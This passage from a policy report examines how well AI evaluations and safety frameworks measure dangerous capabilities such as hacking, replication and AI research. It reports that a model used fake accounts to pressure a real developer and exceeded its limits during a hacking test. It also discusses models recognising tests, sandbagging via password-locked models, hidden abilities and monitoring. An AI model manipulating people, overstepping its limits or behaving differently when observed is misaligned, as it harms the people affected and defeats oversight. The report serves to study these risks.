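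An attacker needs practical skills as well as knowledge, and general scores predict some of those skills too. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the ordinary benchmark scores of weaker models, and found that programming ability mattered most. Zhu tried to predict scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agent work from the other 11 benchmarks. The simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. The gain of four percentage points suggests that a single score leaves out some useful information, but it disappeared with a different type of statistical model.

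Safeguards don't follow general ability in the same way. Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 between general ability and resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). The more capable models of 2024 were, if anything, slightly easier to trick. A regulator therefore can't use a general score to determine whether a model will refuse a dangerous request.

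### How a high correlation can hide a dangerous model

Suppose that 20 models rank in the same order for hacking as for general ability, except that the tenth-best model overall is the best at hacking because its developer trained it specially for that. The rank correlation between the two rankings is still 0.93, but anyone relying on the general score would overlook the most dangerous hacker.

The correlation would also be 0.93 if the best model overall fell to tenth place in hacking because its developer had filtered its training data. In that case, the general score would exaggerate the danger from that model.

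Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. The index also leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores in the informative middle range, so it could omit a model built only for biology.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro after filtering cyberattack material out of its training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this unusually frank for a product launch.

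The model remained strong in other areas. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A general score close to the best models' would not show that Moonshot had filtered anything.

But the filter removed only a small part of what the model had gained. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33% on the hacking test, so the filter removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes had examined Kimi K3 in July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude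 Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filtered successor was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Hacking also improved much more than general coding between the two Kimi models. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 56% to 61%, while the hacking score rose from 33% to 81% even with the filter. Under Epoch AI's formula, an increase in one underlying ability could explain both changes only if the hacking test's slope were about ten times the coding test's. For comparison, the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI differ by less than a factor of three. More likely, the new training improved skills that matter especially for hacking. A regulator who watched only the coding score would have expected a small change in hacking ability.

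### Training computation as a legal threshold

Lawmakers have mostly relied on a simpler proxy for general ability, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts but can get a benchmark score only afterwards. A model also can't lower the figure by deliberately doing badly on a test.

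The usual estimate is

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

so a model with 100 billion parameters passes the European threshold if its training covers more than about 17 trillion tokens.

In the 2024 studies, training computation predicted general ability well. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two among base models, and correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 between computation and hazardous knowledge among chat models. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of similar models, each tenfold increase in computation raises ability by about the same amount. But families differ in how much ability they get from the same computation, so two models trained with 10^25 operations can differ considerably in ability.

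A fixed threshold also misses more models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. A model with that ability could then fall below both thresholds.

Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, has a similar effect. The small model can acquire some of the larger one's skill with much less computation, which a rule that counts only the small model's own training would not reflect. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's tests, would need more than 60 trillion tokens of training to reach the European threshold.

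The count of training computation does not include computation used while a model is running. Yet this can greatly improve results without further training, as it did when models made repeated attempts at Brown, Juravsky and colleagues' software problems and when they had more computing power on AISI's simulated networks.

California's law counts training done after the initial run, but the total amount of training may still be a poor measure of what changed. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more of this later training. If K3 had already passed the threshold, the law would treat the two models alike despite the jump in hacking ability. It would also treat K3.1 Pro the same with or without the filter.

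The European law partly remedies these errors. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. Both steps require evidence about the particular model that the computation figure can't provide.

### Where to set the trigger

A general score, or a computation threshold, works best as a quick way to decide which models need closer testing. For that purpose, the cut-off has to be well below the level at which models are likely to be dangerous.

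Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its hacking skill is two standard deviations above average, a level that about 2% of models reach, and hacking skill has a correlation of 0.86 with general ability. If regulators tested hacking skill only in models whose general scores were also at least two standard deviations above average, they would miss about 71% of the models that had just reached the dangerous level. To catch 99% of those models, they would have to lower the cut-off to about half a standard deviation above average and test 30% of all models, which might still save 70% of the testing.

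The calculation assumes that models vary in the ordinary statistical way, so it doesn't protect against a developer who deliberately builds a specialized model. To catch one, regulators would need other triggers for testing, such as training data concentrated on biology or hacking, or a sudden rise in the score on a single test. A planned release of a model's weights is also a good reason to test, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model.

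If an ordinary general-purpose model scores well below the cut-off, that is reasonable evidence that expensive tests can wait. A score above the cut-off can't show whether the model is dangerous, whether a filter worked or which safeguards the model needs. The leading models of 2026 all score far above any cut-off low enough to be useful, so a general score can no longer replace any of the tests for them.

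## What current evaluation frameworks measure and miss

A general score can't replace separate tests of the leading models, so it matters what those tests measure. Developers and governments have mostly chosen what to test by type of harm. Their frameworks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI research, but almost none for how many copies of a model are running, how fast they work or what access people give them.

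### Five frameworks compared

The table compares three developers' frameworks with two sets of government rules. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. It also uses version 3.1 of Google's framework and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's, which OpenAI has said it is rewriting. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies that sign it can meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. California's SB 53 is the only state law in the table because New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

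"Threshold" means that the framework links a level of the quantity to stronger safeguards. "Developer's choice" means that each developer must set such a level itself. "Assessed" means that developers test the quantity or must consider it, but there is no threshold.

| Quantity | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length and reliability | Part of a threshold | Assessed | Assessed | Assessed | Absent |
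| Copy count | Absent | Absent | Absent | Assessed | Absent |
| Speed of each copy | Absent | Absent | Absent | Assessed | Absent |
| Autonomous replication | Assessed | Assessed | Assessed | Assessed | Assessed |
| Persuasion | Absent | Absent | Threshold | Developer's choice | Absent |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
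| Hacking | Assessed | Threshold | Threshold | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Assessed | Absent |
| Access | Part of a threshold | Absent | Absent | Assessed | Assessed |
| Scale of deployment | Part of a threshold | Absent | Assessed | Assessed | Absent |
| Combinations of abilities | Part of a threshold | Absent | Absent | Assessed | Absent |

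Only the EU Code covers how many copies of a model run and how fast they work. It lists factors that can add to a model's risk, including computing power that lets the model work faster, how easily it can be run in parallel, the tools it can use and how many people use it. Companies have to consider these factors, but the Code doesn't require more protection for ten million copies than for ten thousand.

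Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is the only one that combines access, reliance on the system and several abilities. In the other two developers' frameworks, restricting access is mainly a safeguard applied after a model has crossed another threshold, so giving an existing model more access would not trigger a review. California's law covers access only by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, and it covers replication only as one way for a model to evade control.

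Internal use of models deserves attention. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a model, more capable than Claude Mythos 5, that Anthropic's staff already "heavily used" in August to write software and generate training data. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. That is quick for a report, but a model that can do days of skilled work overnight could do a lot before the report appears. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that a separate framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the document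 as necessary for flexibility.

Separate thresholds can also miss a dangerous combination of abilities. Suppose a plan needs four independent abilities, and a framework sets the threshold for each at an 80% success rate. A model that succeeds 79% of the time at all four crosses no threshold, yet the plan works 39% of the time. A model that reaches 80% on one ability and 5% on the other three crosses a threshold, although its plan works about once in 10,000 tries.

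In one of AISI's 2026 hacking tests, a model combined hacking with manipulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving harmful code. Its task was only to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A hacking score records whether a model reached its target, so it would not have shown that the model also tried to manipulate someone.

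### Why thresholds follow kinds of harm

A threshold is useful only if developers know what to do when a model crosses it, which is easier when thresholds are defined by kind of harm. A model that could help make a virus needs filters for biology questions, while a model that is good at hacking needs different filters. Experts, laws and government agencies also specialize by kind of harm, so a developer can ask virologists about one threshold and network engineers about another. A threshold based on the number of copies of a model gives much less guidance, because a million copies of a program that sorts photographs are harmless and no particular number marks the start of danger.

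Frameworks may also be right not to measure speed and scale separately, because tests of harm already include them indirectly. GPT-6.2 Astra captured AISI's hardest network in 15.4 hours for $168, and a slower model with the same deadline might have failed. Anthropic counts a model as a replacement for its researchers only if it costs no more than five times as much as they do. OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

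This defence works for the settings that testers choose and the prices on the day of the test, but both change. If hacking becomes cheaper as quickly as performance on mathematics and science tests has, about 13-fold a year, an attack that costs $168 will cost $13 a year later. A gang with $10,000 could then attempt about 770 networks instead of 60, even if no individual agent had become more capable. Testers also can't learn what a large group of agents would do by testing one, as the experiments on cheating among teammates showed.

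The domain tests measure speed better than scale. A developer that runs a test once, with one agent and one budget, learns how the system performs only at that scale, and an attacker may operate at a very different one.

### What a pass or a failure proves

Testers can confirm that a model is able to do a dangerous task by seeing it succeed, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the tools, instructions and number of attempts they gave it.

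Evaluations can miss a capability simply because they run too few trials. When a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who can fail safely and makes 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

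More attempts don't help if the testers are using the model badly. Elicitation means trying to bring out a system's full ability in a test, for example by removing its safeguards, giving it better tools or training it on similar tasks. AISI's results on simulated networks show why elicitation matters, since models kept making progress as testers gave them more computing power. A developer that tests with little computing power will underestimate what an attacker with more could achieve.

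Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic replaced both rules with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. It explained that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The new requirement is more sensible than a fixed percentage, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met it. It can also be hard to meet, because a state could spend a year improving a stolen model and a developer rarely has that long to test a new one before release.

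### Tests that are too easy

Many software tests are now too easy for AI models, as are many tests in biology and hacking. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to learn quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

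Although the scores gave no useful upper limit, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't reliably and independently carry out leading research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement depended on the kinds of mistake the model made. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

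Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, after models had saturated its best tests of set tasks.

Harder tests don't stay hard for long. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, tasks four times as long as the best model's horizon will be within a new model's horizon about seven months later. Evaluators may need that long to design the tasks and find skilled people to time doing them.

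### Models that recognise tests

Tests of propensity can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it classifies a situation as a test. Suppose a model detects 90% of tests and misbehaves in 2% of those, but misbehaves in 20% of undetected tests and real situations. Testers will see misbehaviour 3.8% of the time (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%), about a fifth of the real rate. Running more tests would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

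Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated, and this belief seems to have made it more reckless. A developer therefore can't correct test results simply by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

AISI and Anthropic tested the same models in simulations of the summer's incident. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the newer models, because an improvement from training may carry over to real work, while one that comes from recognising the test may disappear.

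METR (2026) had raised the same issue in March about an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk and disagreed with the company mainly because the model's awareness of being tested could have weakened the evidence that it was aligned.

Evaluators who study records of real use don't have to build a convincing imitation of real work. METR moved in this direction when it assessed agents already in use inside four AI companies, instead of testing one new model before release. But serious misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in such records, or a capable system may hide it.

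### From test scores to written arguments

Developers have responded to these problems by relying less on scores. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and began to require a case that its models were far enough from each threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic asks for "a strong argument" that a given kind of harm will not happen, and says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will settle the matter.

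The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what such an argument looks like. The 186-page report, published in August, divides the case into eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is present everywhere, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
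4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations would do little expected harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or limited to certain situations.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and present everywhere.
7. The company has considered enough ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

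Unlike an ability test, a list of claims like this can include what a model has access to and how closely people watch it. A reader can also see which step is weakest. Here it is probably the sixth, since "somewhat likely" leaves considerable room for failure. The limitations listed in the report include the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that abilities and propensities change suddenly as models grow.

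A written argument has no failing score. Anthropic changed its rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the incidents in which its models attacked outside systems. Anthropic published no number for this threat with either rating, so readers can't tell how much the risk rose. The change also reflects poorly on the tests, because accidents prompted it.

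At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the argument is good enough. The company aims for outside review but requires it only for a heavily redacted report on models that have crossed the AI research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for it. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and suggests that third parties should ultimately judge all leading developers.

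The consequences of a bad evaluation result have also become less definite. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin charges that the 2026 version of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it is about to build a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same.

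### METR's review of the misalignment case

In October, METR published an outside review of the August misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

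They thought much less of the argument itself. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR describes its review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes during Anthropic's check, none of which altered a conclusion. A company has more reason to block a harsh review than a mild one, and this one is fairly harsh, so Anthropic's power to block or redact it is a weak reason to doubt METR's criticisms.

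A safety argument that depends on a model's limited ability gets weaker with each new model. In a simplified calculation, the risk is the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, times the chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried, times the chance that safeguards would fail. With invented values of 5%, 1% and 40%, the risk is 0.02%. Raising the second value to 50% makes the risk 1%, fifty times as high. To bring it back down, Anthropic would have to make misalignment or a failure of safeguards fifty times less likely, and METR found those parts of the case least convincing.

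### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued that better tests alone would not solve these problems. They accepted that evaluations can show a minimum level of ability and, with enough effort, assess some risks of misuse. But they argued that evaluations cannot show a maximum level of ability, reliably predict what future models will do, or robustly assess the danger from AI systems that act on their own.

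Testing reveals more about misuse than about autonomous action. Testers can act as human attackers, and if they are more skilled and patient than most attackers, their failure to misuse a model suggests that most attackers would fail too. But they can't imitate a system that is better than they are at hacking or planning, and such a system might have reasons to hide what it can do. Predicting a model's capabilities matters because the model may already be dangerous inside the company before anyone has finished testing it.

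In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list assumptions that safety conclusions usually depend on. Evaluators assume that they have thought of all the important threats, that success at a test task predicts success at the real one, and that they have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and to stop development if the developers can't.

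One reply is that testers can rule out a difficult plan by showing that a model fails at an easier step the plan requires. For example, a model that can't install software on a rented computer can't run a hidden population of its own copies. This reasoning was strong in 2023, when models failed at elementary steps. It is now weaker for each ability where models pass the tests, though METR's judgement about Mythos 5 shows that observed weaknesses can still provide some evidence of a model's limits.

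In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples of the task often recovered the full ability without the password. This suggests that testers can find many abilities a model doesn't show at first. But the researchers had installed the locks themselves and had good examples of the hidden skill. Testers may have no such examples for a task that no human can do, and a model that deliberately hides an ability might resist the extra training.

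Developers can also try to make safety depend less on knowing a model's limits. They could assume the model is hostile and instruct another model to act as the attacker, to test whether their monitoring and restrictions would stop it. Safety then depends more on these safeguards, which people can inspect and repair. But the attacker must be about as capable as the model it stands in for, so developers still need some knowledge of that model's limits.

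Barnett and Thiergart seem right that a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test can't prove it safe. By 2026, Anthropic's use of written arguments and METR's doubts about them were both consistent with that view. The pair's case against using tests to assess ordinary misuse is weaker, because testers can often work harder than the attacker would. The main remaining disagreement is over what to do when nobody can justify the assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes that companies slow down enough to manage the risk.

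### Measurements that developers could add

Several of the missing quantities are cheap to measure. The table gives rough costs for one round of each measurement. These estimates use the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's network and assume pay of $25 an hour for novices and $100 an hour for skilled testers. They exclude the cost of laboratories and building test environments.

| Measurement | What it would add | Rough cost |
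|---|---|---|
| Report the number of agents running, their speed and how many do internal work | Copy count, speed and scale | A few days of staff time |
| Report agents' permissions and the share of their code changes that nobody reviews | Access | A few weeks of staff time |
| Hide a harmless unauthorised agent inside the company and time how long staff take to find and stop it | Ability to regain control | A few weeks of staff time and some interrupted work |
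| Run a hacking test 12 times at each of five budgets | How ability changes with money and speed | $10,000 |
| Give the same goal to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents | How ability changes with the number of copies | $190,000 |
| Repeat a laboratory trial the size of Active Site's | Novices' practical skill with current models | Up to $600,000 in pay |
| Have three people complete each of 38 new 100-hour tasks | An upper limit on ability at long tasks | $1.1 million in pay |

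The first two items would mostly use records that companies already keep for billing and security. Anthropic's policy says the company already plans to gather logs of all critical AI development, so it would not need a new system to count unreviewed changes. Even the most expensive item costs little compared with training a leading model.

A combined test belongs on the list too, though its cost is harder to estimate. Testers could give an agent a goal that requires it to hack a system, deceive a simulated employee and then keep its access while a security team looks for it. This would show whether abilities that are strong separately also work together, and whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another. The test would need a sealed network, as AISI's experience with Mythos 5 shows.

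Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to disclosure than money. Rivals could learn a lot from exact numbers of agents, and attackers could learn a lot from a list of weak points. Anthropic has already redacted much of the evidence in METR's study of the company's research speed because of concern about helping rivals. Companies could publish broad ranges, such as one to ten million agents, and give exact figures to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

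Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check such figures continuously. Amodei wants legislation to require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. A limit on self-improvement would need an agreed industry-wide measure of its speed, which none of the five frameworks provides. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

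Time may limit testing more than money does. Anthropic has said it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research. Two weeks is long enough for the tests of budget and team size but not for an eight-week laboratory trial. A developer could run the slow trials on one model in each generation and use the quick tests to look for large jumps in between.

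New measurements would also give developers a reason to retest a model after release. A framework could require retesting whenever the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls tenfold, the number of running agents grows tenfold, or a company lets a model approve its own code. At recent rates, the fall in cost would trigger a retest about every 11 months. Even if the number of agents grew as fast as the world's capacity to run them, that growth would trigger one only about every 18 months.
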